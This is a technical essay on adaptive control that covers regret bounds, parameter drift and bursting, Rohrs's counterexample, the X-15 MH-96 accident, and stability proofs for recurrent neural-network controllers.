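The controller above is *direct* because it adjusts its own gain without estimating the plant. An *indirect* controller estimates the plant and calculates the gains from the estimate. Safe AI Lab's *Introduction to Adaptive Control* (2020) gives an example with a = 1, b = 3 and the reference model ẋm = −4·xm + 4·r. An indirect scheme would estimate a and b and use them to compute the ideal control u = −(5/3)·x + (4/3)·r. A direct scheme would adjust the two gains themselves. The indirect scheme divides by its estimate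 of b, so an estimate near zero produces a very large gain. Its performance also depends on the estimates converging to the true values.

Both schemes usually follow *certainty equivalence*, which means they use the current estimate as if it were exact. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse that, for linear plants with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of its later estimates. Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" part, in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the actions do affect accuracy.

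Probing can help a great deal when the unknown number multiplies the action. Take x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) at x = 1, where b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected square of the next state is 1 + u², so a controller that looks one step ahead does nothing, learns nothing about b, and leaves x at 1 forever. An action of 0.1 moves x to either 1.1 or 0.9, which reveals b, and the next action can bring x to zero. Over two steps the expected sum of squares is 1.01, compared with 2 for doing nothing. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) finds the same pattern in a similar scalar system, where the best actions lie on either side of zero. In half of all cases, though, the probe first moves x away from its target to 1.1, which would break a safety limit of 1.05 that the controller that does nothing would respect.

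A *dual* controller weighs learning against control. Computing the best one is intractable in general, as *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes, but a few cases now have exact solutions. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025), the controller computes a score from past data and compares it with 2·α²·|x|², where α is the plant's known growth factor. If the score is at least that large, the controller uses certainty equivalence. Otherwise, it adds a random component to its action. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, treats plants whose single input has an uncertain effect, possibly of unknown sign, so that no fixed linear controller can stabilize them. In a simulation of an unstable two-state plant, the controller stayed inactive for three steps, randomized its action for one step, and quickly learned the input's effect.

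Rantzer's guarantee limits the expected sum of squared deviations and actions relative to the sum of squared disturbances. With the constants in that example, if the squared disturbances sum to 1, the guarantee allows a root-mean-square deviation of up to about 32. The simulated deviations may well be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

### Low regret and the single bad moment

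Much recent theory measures adaptive controllers by *regret*, the extra cost of having to learn. In the standard setting, *online linear-quadratic control*, the plant is x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t) with unknown matrices A and B, and each step costs xᵀ·Q·x + uᵀ·R·u for chosen weights Q and R. If J* is the best achievable average cost for someone who knows A and B, then

Regret(T) = Σ (cost at step t − J*), summed over T steps

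If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step tends to zero.

A controller can't get there just by using the best gain for its current estimate, because good control hides information. If u = −x at every step of a scalar plant, the data reveal only a − b. The plants with a = 1.2, b = 1 and with a = 2.2, b = 2 look identical. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the actions. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that, for noise of variance σ², regret scales as

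1/σ² + T·σ²

Noise with variance σ² directly adds a control cost proportional to Tσ² over T steps. Estimation error adds more. After T steps the squared error is roughly 1/(Tσ²), and the extra control cost per step is proportional to it, so the total over T steps is proportional to 1/σ². Ignoring constants, the sum Tσ² + 1/σ² is smallest at σ² = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T. For 10,000 steps, the variance is then 0.01 and the regret is 200.

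Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on √T regret growth in general. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Additive Exploration* (2023) obtains the same rate when the controller sees only part of the state. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce regret. If only a few parameters are unknown and ordinary operation reveals them, regret can grow as slowly as log² T, according to *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024).

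*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) points out that the certainty-equivalence results require an initial controller that already stabilizes the plant, which in practice means that the uncertainty was small to begin with. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, avoid this condition by putting a direct adaptive controller in a fast inner loop and leaving optimization to a slower outer loop. Exploration then serves only to lower the cost, and an operator can switch it off at any time without losing stability. However, their proof requires known bounds on the parameters and a stable reference model that the plant can match. In simulations of a marginally unstable plant, their controller and a standard one performed equally well when the initial gains stabilized the plant. When the initial gains did not, the other methods incurred large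 costs before recovering, while theirs kept the state much smaller.

These bounds limit only the total extra cost over a run, so the state can still move far from its target at a particular moment. Suppose the cost is x² and the regret bound is exactly √T. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 100, which allows one excursion to about x = 10 if the controller is near-optimal the rest of the time. Over a million steps it allows an excursion to about x = 32, even though the average extra cost is ten times lower. The model has no walls for the plant to hit, so the simulated plant returns from such an excursion and keeps running. The exploration noise is also strongest at the start, when the controller has the least data about the plant.

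Requiring safety throughout the run can make low regret impossible. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) considers controllers that must stay safe under every plant that is plausible at the start. In one example, each command u to a device earns a reward of u and uses up θ·u² of a limited thermal margin, where θ is 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. The controller's only evidence about θ is a noisy reading of θ·u.

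Suppose the margin is 4, the noise variance is 1, the largest command is 1 and the run lasts T = 1,000 steps. A controller that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000, while one that always stays within the worn device's margin earns at most about 63. To exceed that margin with a failure probability of at most 1/T², the controller needs about 2·ln T, or 13.8, units of statistical evidence. The small commands that are safe for a worn device can yield at most 2 units, however long the controller waits. The rest would have to come from larger commands, which the controller can't justify without that evidence. Saligrama proves that regret grows in proportion to T in such cases.

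Safe adaptation is easier when a safe experiment is also informative, can be repeated, and returns the plant to a state from which it can continue. In Saligrama's braking example, maximal braking meets these conditions. It is the safest action available, and it also shows how well the brakes work. A controller that uses it limits regret to the order of √(T·log T) while keeping the safety guarantee.

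## Why have adaptive controllers with stability proofs still failed?

The standard proof is correct, but it assumes that the plant has no disturbances and exactly follows the designer's equation. No real machine meets these conditions. In the early 1980s, researchers found that small departures from them could destabilize controllers that others had recently proved stable, sometimes after the controllers had performed very well for a long time.

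### Parameter drift

Suppose a disturbance d, such as a steady wind, also pushes on the plant from the proof:

ẋ = a·x + u + d

The derivative of the Lyapunov function then gains one term:

V̇ = −am·e² + e·d

If |d| never exceeds D, V still falls whenever |e| is larger than D/am. Below that level, e·d can exceed am·e², and V can grow. The tracking error is small there, so the growth comes from the gain error k̃. V̇ doesn't depend on k̃, so nothing reduces the gain error, however large it gets. Engineers call this *parameter drift*.

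Take the earlier values a = am = γ = 1, with no command and the gain already at its correct value of 2. The tracking error is then x itself, and the update rule is again dk̂/dt = x². A constant disturbance holds x near d/(k̂ − 1), and the gain therefore follows approximately

(k̂ − 1)³ = 1 + 3·d²·t

With a disturbance of d = 0.1, the gain reaches 7.2 after a little more than two hours. Meanwhile, the tracking error x falls from 0.1 to 0.016, so to an engineer watching it, the controller appears to be improving steadily. But if measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 7.2. Halving the disturbance delays the failure to about nine hours but doesn't prevent it.

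### Bursting

The controller for the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t) computes its estimate from a single step, so it can go wrong much faster. Suppose a = 1.2, the estimate is exact, and a disturbance of 0.05 arrives when x = 0.02:

| Step | State x | Estimate â | Action u | Disturbance w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.2 | −0.024 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 3.7 | −0.185 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0 |
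| 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate in step 2 is (0.05 + 0.024)/0.02 = 3.7, because the formula has no term for the disturbance. A disturbance w shifts the estimate by w/x, which makes the next state −w²/x. At x = 0.001, the same disturbance of 0.05 makes the next state −2.5, fifty times the size of the disturbance. Good control makes the error in the estimate larger because it brings x closer to zero. If x and w are both spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the next state exceeds 1 in magnitude in about one case in 60. Someone able to choose the disturbances could cause this deliberately.

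This is *bursting*, a sudden large deviation after a quiet period. A burst usually ends by itself, because a large deviation carries a lot of information about *a*. In the table, the estimate is exact again by step 3. The plant then returns to the quiet state in which the next burst can start.

Anderson and Gevers's *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control* lists very large signals before convergence as one of the field's three basic problems, but in this example the large signal comes after the estimate has converged.

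### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs, then a young researcher, challenged the new stability proofs at a series of conferences from 1980 onward. In the published version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a model reference controller on the plant

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u

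Here y is the measured output, and s stands for taking the rate of change. The first factor is the plant that the designer knows about. The second represents faster, unmodeled dynamics and is almost exactly 1 for slow signals, so slow tests would not reveal it.

With only the first factor, constant feedback u = −K·y is stable at every positive gain K. With both factors, the loop obeys

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458·K = 0

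and the standard stability test for a cubic requires 31 × 259 > 229 + 458·K, or K below about 17. At that limit, the loop oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second, which is about 2.6 cycles per second.

The adaptive controller can cross the limit because its update rule multiplies the error by the measured output and integrates the product. If both signals contain the same sine wave, their product contains sin²(ωt), which averages one half, so the integral grows steadily. A small, bounded oscillation can therefore produce an unbounded change in the controller's gain. Rohrs and colleagues describe this part of the controller as an operator with infinite gain.

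They identify two routes to instability. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, which has the same effect as reversing its sign. The correction then reinforces the oscillation that it should cancel. At other frequencies, the oscillation may stay small while the feedback gain drifts upward until the loop becomes unstable. The simulations produced both:

| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
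|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin(8t) | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | Unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5·sin(8t) | Output seemed to settle; unstable within 10 minutes |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output seemed to settle; unstable within 19 minutes |

In the first simulation, the gains were still well within the range that would have been stable if they had been constant, so an engineer who checked each gain separately would have found nothing wrong.

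Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, the same dependence on d² as in the drift formula above. They concluded that engineers should use the existing algorithms only alongside a backup controller known to be stable or some other safeguard.

The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading adaptive control theorist, directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. Åström accepted the simulations but blamed the choice of command. As in the earlier example with two gains, a constant command left a line of equally good gain pairs, and disturbances could push the gains along it. A sine wave that is slow and large enough determines both gains and stops the drift. Where engineers can't choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they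 are not informative enough, adding small test movements or switching off adaptation.

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that rich signals help, but warned that the loop might still tolerate only tiny modeling errors. The inputs that destabilized their loop were persistently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must be at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. A robot arm that must hold a part still may not be able to supply such excitation.

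Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. The review explains it alongside bursting and the failures of the MIT rule, and gives remedies. The counterexample shows that a proof for the simplified plant may not carry over to a real plant that resembles it. Changing the command was enough to stop the drift, so the counterexample doesn't justify rejecting adaptation altogether.

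### Repairs and their costs

A **dead zone** switches off adaptation when the error is too small to be informative. In the continuous example, the gain stays constant whenever |e| is below D/am, so V can't grow while the gain is adapting. But the designer must know D, and a disturbance larger than D can restart the drift. The controller also stops correcting errors below the threshold, even after the disturbance has gone. For the discrete plant, the designer could have the estimate update only after a step that starts with |x| ≥ 0.25. A disturbance of 0.05 could then shift the estimate by at most 0.2, but a wrong initial estimate would go uncorrected until |x| reached 0.25.

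**Leakage** continually pulls the gain back toward zero:

dk̂/dt = γ·(e·x − σ·k̂)

where σ sets the strength of the pull. This adds a term to V̇ that becomes strongly negative when the gain error is large, so the gain stays bounded without a known limit on the disturbance. The pull also acts when the gain is correct. In the example with a = γ = 1, no command and no disturbance, the original controller brings x to zero. With σ = 0.01, x instead settles 0.1 away from zero, with the gain at 1. As x shrinks, the leak lowers the gain until the plant is on the edge of instability, and the remaining deviation is just large enough to offset the leak. Pulling the gain toward a good guess instead of zero avoids this, but the designer then needs a guess that already stabilizes the plant.

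**Normalization** divides the update by the size of the signals:

dk̂/dt = γ·e·x / (1 + x²)

With normalization, the gain in the same example can change by at most γ per second, so a large signal cannot suddenly push it far off. But adaptation becomes slower when the plant is far from its target. Starting from a gain of zero, normalization raises the peak deviation from 1.41 to 2.11 when x starts at 1, and from 3.16 to 5.12 when x starts at 3. Normalization also does little against slow drift, where x is small and the divisor is close to 1.

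**Projection** confines the estimate to a range the designer trusts. If a lies between 1.0 and 1.4, the false estimate of 3.7 in the burst example becomes 1.4, and the next state is −0.01 instead of −0.125. The estimate is off by at most 0.4, so each step multiplies the deviation by at most 0.4 and adds at most 0.05. In the long run, the deviation stays below about 0.05/(1 − 0.4) = 0.083. But if damage changes a to 3, the estimate stays at 1.4 and the deviation grows by 60% per step. Without projection, the controller would have found the new value after one undisturbed step.

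A trained estimator can have a similar effect without an explicit limit. In the burst example, the guess derived earlier for plants centered on a = 1 would be about 1.004, and the next state would be about 0.01. However, a neural network only learns this tendency in training, and nothing enforces it on an unfamiliar history.

For Rohrs's plant, keeping the feedback gain below 17 would stop slow drift from carrying it past the stability limit. But a designer who knew only the simple model would have no reason to choose 17, and the first simulation became unstable with gains well inside the stable range. Limiting the gain therefore does not by itself prove stability. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove stability for linear plants whose states the controller can measure in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. Their proof uses the fact that the loop behaves like an ordinary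 linear system while a parameter sits at the edge of its allowed range, and it removes an earlier restriction on the plant's starting state. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes finding useful, quantified stability margins as a problem that had remained open since the foundations of robust adaptive control were laid in the early 1980s.

### L1 adaptive control

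Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed *L1 adaptive control* to allow fast estimation without passing every rapid change in the estimate to the motor. For the continuous example, the method collects everything unknown into one signal σ, no longer the leakage strength:

ẋ = −am·x + u + σ, where σ = (a + am)·x + d

A fast estimator computes σ̂ by comparing the plant with a simulated model. The controller then cancels σ̂ through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones:

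u̇ = −ω·(u + σ̂)

A larger ω makes the filter faster, which lets the controller correct quicker disturbances but also makes the loop more sensitive to delays and unmodeled dynamics.

To see what the adaptation contributes, suppose the estimator is infinitely fast, so that σ̂ = σ. Since σ = ẋ + am·x − u, the filter equation becomes u̇ = −ω·(ẋ + am·x). Starting with x and u at zero, integration gives

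u = −ω·x − ω·am·∫x dτ

This is a *proportional-integral controller*, a standard industrial design with two constant gains. Even without delays, it stabilizes the plant only if ω is greater than a, so the designer must still know roughly how unstable the plant can be.

Critics, including the control theorists Romeo Ortega and Petros Ioannou, have objected in print that L1 control approaches a fixed linear controller of this kind, which raises the question of why it needs to adapt. Hovakimyan and Cao say the design is meant to separate fast estimation from robustness. The equivalence derived here is exact only in the limit, and only when the input's effect is known. The resemblance partly helps safety, because engineers can calculate how much delay a linear controller tolerates. But it also means that a fixed controller may offer much of the same benefit and be easier to check.

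### The X-15 accident

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller happened before these proofs existed. *Adaptive Control* describes early flight control as a "brave era" in which engineers flew new schemes with little analysis. The third X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller with no stability proof. The aircraft's accident arose partly from actuator limits, which the standard proof leaves out.

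As the X-15 climbed out of the atmosphere and came back, the pressure of the oncoming air on its tail varied from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals. Its adaptive controller, the MH-96, therefore had to move the tail more in thin air than in dense air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small.

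The system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. The other two X-15s had conventional controllers, and pilots rated the two kinds about equally in most phases of flight. The adaptive one was better on return from space, where it damped the aircraft's swings before the air became dense. It also compensated for trim changes and, with its backup channels, for some electronic failures. As a result, pilots generally didn't notice the failures, and some were uneasy about losing familiar cues.

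The gain adjustment depended on detecting a small oscillation in the control signals, which other signals could interfere with. Electrical noise, turbulence or pilot commands could lower the gain when the aircraft needed it to be high. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so that the gain rose too far. The tail actuators then reached their maximum speed and lagged behind their commands, which kept the oscillation going. On two flights, this briefly left the pilot without roll control, because pitch was using all the available movement of the tail surfaces that controlled both.

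On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on the aircraft's last flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an experiment's motor began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept saying the flight was going well. The aircraft slowly turned sideways. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer in thin air, but probably misread a two-mode attitude display. At 10:34:01, he reported a spin.

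The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. After another seven seconds, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Later analyses differ on how the controller contributed. NASA's 1971 account emphasizes the loss of damping and control, which let motions left over from the spin continue until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction directly to the loads from the controller's own oscillation. But they say the electrical disturbance started the accident, and they fault NASA's management for not testing the experiment properly. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared, and that switching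 off the MH-96 when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight control and instrument failures, which also affected the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

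In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern controller would have saved the aircraft. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. In simulations with their reconstruction of the MH-96, this loss produced a slow drift in heading, a spin and an oscillating gain, much as in the accident. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one stayed within the planned limits of its wing-rocking maneuver and never recovered from the spin.

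Dydek and colleagues' replacement controller adapts several parameters, measures more of the aircraft's motion, and uses different baseline gains for different flight conditions. It also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators at their limits, and ignores that part when it adapts. When they simulated the same failure with this controller, the aircraft recovered and completed the maneuver. They conclude that all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

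That conclusion goes well beyond the test. The simulation covered one failure, chosen to resemble the accident. On the real aircraft, the electrical fault also disrupted instruments and the pilot's decisions, and a better update rule would not have corrected the display. The 2010 revision of the analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, says only that the interaction between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

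### Later flight tests

NASA later flew a neural-network adaptive controller on a modified F-15, with simulated damage and failures. Adaptation improved performance when simulated damage made the aircraft less stable. It gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed, and it tended to cause pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

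Engineers have also turned Rohrs's counterexample into a flight test. They put an L1 adaptive controller on a small unmanned aircraft and artificially introduced dynamics that the controller's design had left out. The aircraft remained stable and performed predictably, both in laboratory simulations with the real flight hardware and in flight. The researchers chose the added dynamics, so the flights tested the method against a known kind of modeling error, under conditions much milder than a return from space.

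Engineers continued to use the idea behind the MH-96 after its accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System, the agency's heavy rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. In this design, a conventional controller provides most of the control, and adaptation can change its overall gain only within fixed limits.

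## Can a learned policy with memory be proved stable?

In the classical proofs, the designer chooses an update rule that cancels the troublesome terms in V̇. The designer of a recurrent network cannot do this, because training sets all the weights at once and the entries of the hidden state have no physical meaning. Some researchers instead take a trained network and have a computer search for a proof that the closed loop is safe. Others restrict the network's structure so that the loop is stable for any weights.

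### Computing every state the loop can reach

*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of initial states and computes, for each later step, a set that contains every state the loop could be in. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no trajectory from the initial set enters that region during the steps computed.

The direct way to cover T steps is to *unroll* the loop by copying the network T times and connecting each copy to the next through a model of the plant. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that the T copies can make the problem intractable, even for policies without memory. It therefore also considers a method that needs less computation, which encloses the reachable states in a rectangle every few steps and continues from that rectangle.

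However, keeping a separate range for each quantity loses information. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and u = −0.5·x, so that x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that stores only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its next range for x is −1.5 to 1.5. After five steps, its bound on |x| is 7.6, while the true maximum is 0.03.

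This loss is especially severe for adaptive controllers. For the plant with unknown a between 0.5 and 1.5, the next state is (a − â)·x, which is 0 when the controller has just computed the correct estimate, â = a. But a rectangle around all possible values of a and â also contains a = 1.5 with â = 0.5, for which the deviation doesn't shrink. The rectangle discards the relation between a and â, which holds what the controller has learned.

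*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) keeps such relations by computing sets of pairs, each containing an initial state and the state it leads to. The networks use the *ReLU* function, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit whose input could have either sign adds a yes-or-no variable to the description of the set, to cover both cases.

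The example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with 4 memory units models the carts, and another with 8 imitates a conventional controller. Three units were undecided at the second time step and nine at the fifth, which gives at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations. If the number kept rising by two per step, a ten-second run of 100 steps would have about 200 undecided units and up to 10⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers can skip many combinations, but the worst case grows exponentially.

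To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu treat only some units exactly and replace the bent ReLU graph of each remaining unit with the triangle that encloses it. If a unit's input lies between α and β, its triangle has area −α·β/2, and they keep the units with the largest triangles exact. The resulting sets contain the exact ones plus some excess, so a finding of "safe" remains valid, but a finding of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. When they treated only two of the nine units exactly, the sets were visibly larger than when they treated all nine exactly.

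The proof covers five steps of 0.1 seconds each, starting from an empty memory. Extending it to unlimited time would require an invariant set that includes the hidden state. The proof is also about two trained networks, one of which models the carts, so it applies to real carts only if someone bounds the difference between them and that model.

### Replacing each nonlinearity with a bound

A different method gives up exact trajectories and gains a proof for unlimited time. It uses the fact that the function tanh, a common nonlinearity in recurrent networks, always lies between 0 and its input. For w = tanh(v), this gives the *quadratic constraint*

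w·(v − w) ≥ 0

Suppose a plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x + u has the recurrent controller

u = −0.7·x + h, with h(t+1) = 0.4·tanh(x)

The loop is then x(t+1) = 0.5·x + h. The function x² fails as a Lyapunov function, because from x = 0 and h = 0.4 it rises from 0 to 0.16. But V = x² + 2.5·h² includes the memory. Since (0.5·x + h)² is at most 0.5·x² + 2·h², and tanh(x)² is at most x², the next value of V is at most

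0.5·x² + 2·h² + 2.5·0.16·x² = 0.9·x² + 2·h² ≤ 0.9·V

V therefore falls by at least 10% at every step.

Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, automate this argument. A solver searches for a matrix P such that V = ζᵀ·P·ζ, where ζ is the augmented state, shrinks by a factor ρ² or better per step. The search takes the form of a *linear matrix inequality*, a kind of problem that standard software can solve. If it succeeds and the memory starts at zero, then

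|x(k)| ≤ √c · ρᵏ · |x(0)|

where c is the ratio of P's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. In the example, c = 2.5, so the deviation can never exceed 1.58 times its initial value. For c = 10,000, the same formula would permit a hundredfold overshoot.

The proof uses nothing about tanh except the bound, so it must also hold if every tanh unit outputs zero. It can therefore succeed for an unstable plant only if the network's linear connections stabilize the plant on their own, as −0.7·x does here. This excludes some networks that are in fact stable. Engineers can use a tighter bound if they know that the signals stay small. For example, when v is between −1 and 1, tanh(v) is at least 0.76 times v in size. The proof then holds only for trajectories that stay in that range.

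Gu and colleagues apply the test during training. After each learning step, they move the weights to a nearby setting that satisfies the inequality. They tried this in simulation on six tasks, including a cart-pole, vehicle steering and a power grid. The certified controllers converged in every task. Controllers from ordinary training diverged when started from some states in every task except vehicle steering, where the vehicle is stable without control.

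The proofs for the two inverted pendulums use ρ = 1, so they guarantee that the state stays bounded but not that it returns to upright. For the nonlinear pendulum, the bound on gravity's effect holds only within 1.4 radians (80 degrees) of upright.

The other obstacle is network size. Five of the six tasks used networks with 16 hidden states and 16 tanh units. The number of unknowns in the solver's problem grows with the square of the total number of states and units, and the work usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the network therefore multiplies the work by about 64, and going from a total of 32 to 1,024 would multiply it by about a billion. This extra work arises only in training, so a deployed controller runs as fast as any other of its size.

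The method can also handle an imperfectly known plant by treating the unknown part as another bounded nonlinearity. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for a broader class of recurrent networks and for plants with bounded nonlinearities. But a simple bound allows the unknown part to behave differently at every step. A proof based on such a bound shows that the controller tolerates the uncertainty, but does not account for anything the controller learns about the plant.

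### Reacting only to surprises

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) build stability into the controller's structure. They start from a conventional *base controller* that already stabilizes the plant, and add an *observer*, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts the next measurement. A neural network called a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN) receives only the difference between prediction and measurement, the "surprise", and outputs a correction to the base controller's action. They call the design Youla-REN, after the network and Dante Youla, whose work in the 1970s described all stabilizing controllers for a linear plant in this way.

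In the example plant with a = 1.2, let the base controller be u = −0.7·x and let q be the network's correction:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + q(t) + w(t)

If the model is exact, the surprise at each step equals the last disturbance w. The network's actions can't change the disturbance, so the network adds no new feedback loop, and the plant stays bounded as long as the network's gain is finite. Measured by peak size, the plant's gain here is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the network's gain is also 2, a plant that starts at zero can deviate by at most 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 times the largest disturbance.

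A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is stable by construction for any values of its parameters, and a designer can also set an upper limit on its gain. Ordinary gradient training can then optimize any reward without producing an unstable control loop.

The formal guarantee concerns *contraction*, which means that trajectories from different starting points converge when they receive the same inputs. It assumes that the base controller makes the plant contract, that the observer also contracts and reproduces the plant exactly when there are no disturbances, and that the functions involved are reasonably smooth. Every stable network then gives a contracting loop if the plant is linear or the controller can measure the plant's full state. In these cases, the design can also represent every controller that gives a contracting loop.

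For nonlinear plants with incomplete information, Barbara and colleagues found a counterexample:

x(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| + q(t) + w(t)

The observer runs the same equation without w, and the correction is q = min(2.5 − 5·s, 0), where s is the surprise. Under a constant disturbance of 2, x settles near −1.4 if the plant starts at 0 and the observer at −1. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, x cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The correction affects the observer's error through the absolute values, so the two again form a feedback loop. Barbara and colleagues can still prove that trajectories stay within a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, and that the tube's width is proportional to the disturbances.

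A wrong model also restores the feedback loop. If the observer in the linear example uses a = 1 when the true value is 1.2, the surprise becomes w + 0.2·x. A correction changes x by up to twice its own size, and 0.2 of that change returns in the next surprise. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees stability if the product of the gains around a loop is below 1. Here that condition holds if the network's gain is below 1/(0.2 × 2) = 2.5. A larger model error lowers this limit, so the designer can safely allow only weaker corrections. With an error of 0.5, the limit is 1.

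Barbara and colleagues tested the design in three simulations. In one, the reward penalized only control effort, so the highest-reward policy was to do nothing and let the plant become unstable. Youla-REN reduced control effort while keeping the plant stable. Another used a plant whose optimal controller tolerates almost no error. For comparison, the researchers added a REN to the base controller but gave it the raw measurements instead of the surprises. Some of these controllers looked stable during the 100-second training runs but diverged when the runs continued longer.

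The third test is closest to adaptation. It used a linear cart-pole whose pole weighed between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, and the controller was not given the mass. The base controller was stable over the whole range, and the researchers used the small-gain theorem to limit the network's gain. Youla-REN remained stable for every mass and performed about as well as a constant linear controller designed for the true mass. A version with a linear network did noticeably worse, which suggests that the nonlinear network had learned to adapt to the mass. An LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, added to the same base controller also worked for most masses, but it became unstable with light poles in runs longer than those in training.

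Without the observer, a network that acted on raw measurements needed a gain limit more than 200 times lower to pass the same stability test, and it performed far worse. In this task, then, guaranteeing stability reduced performance only slightly, provided that the designer already had a good model and a working controller.

### How switching can destabilize a plant

The weights of these networks stay fixed after training. If a robot changes its controller during operation, as in test-time training, proving that each version is stable on its own is not enough to show that the system is stable.

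Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and two controllers each remember one past state:

Controller A: u(t) = 0.4·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1)

Controller B: u(t) = −2.4·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1)

They give the loops x(t+1) = 1.4·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1) and x(t+1) = −1.4·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1). Both are stable, and deviations eventually shrink by about 29% per step. Starting from x = 1 with a previous state of 0, the plant moves as follows:

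| Step | A only | B only | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | −2.46 |
| 3 | 1.34 | −1.34 | −4.14 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 7.03 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −20.2 |

Under A, successive states usually have the same sign, so the two terms in its equation partly cancel. Under B, the signs alternate, and the terms also cancel. Just after a switch, the last two states still follow the old controller's sign pattern, so the new controller's terms add together. If each controller ran long enough between switches, the deviation would shrink by more than the switch enlarges it.

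The last column also describes a single fixed controller, u(t) = −0.5·x(t−1), on a plant whose own a alternates between 1.4 and −1.4. An engineer who tested that controller at each value of a separately would find two stable loops. Likewise, even if a policy that adapts in context would stabilize the plant under every frozen context, the loop can still diverge while the context changes.

### Updating a controller without losing stability

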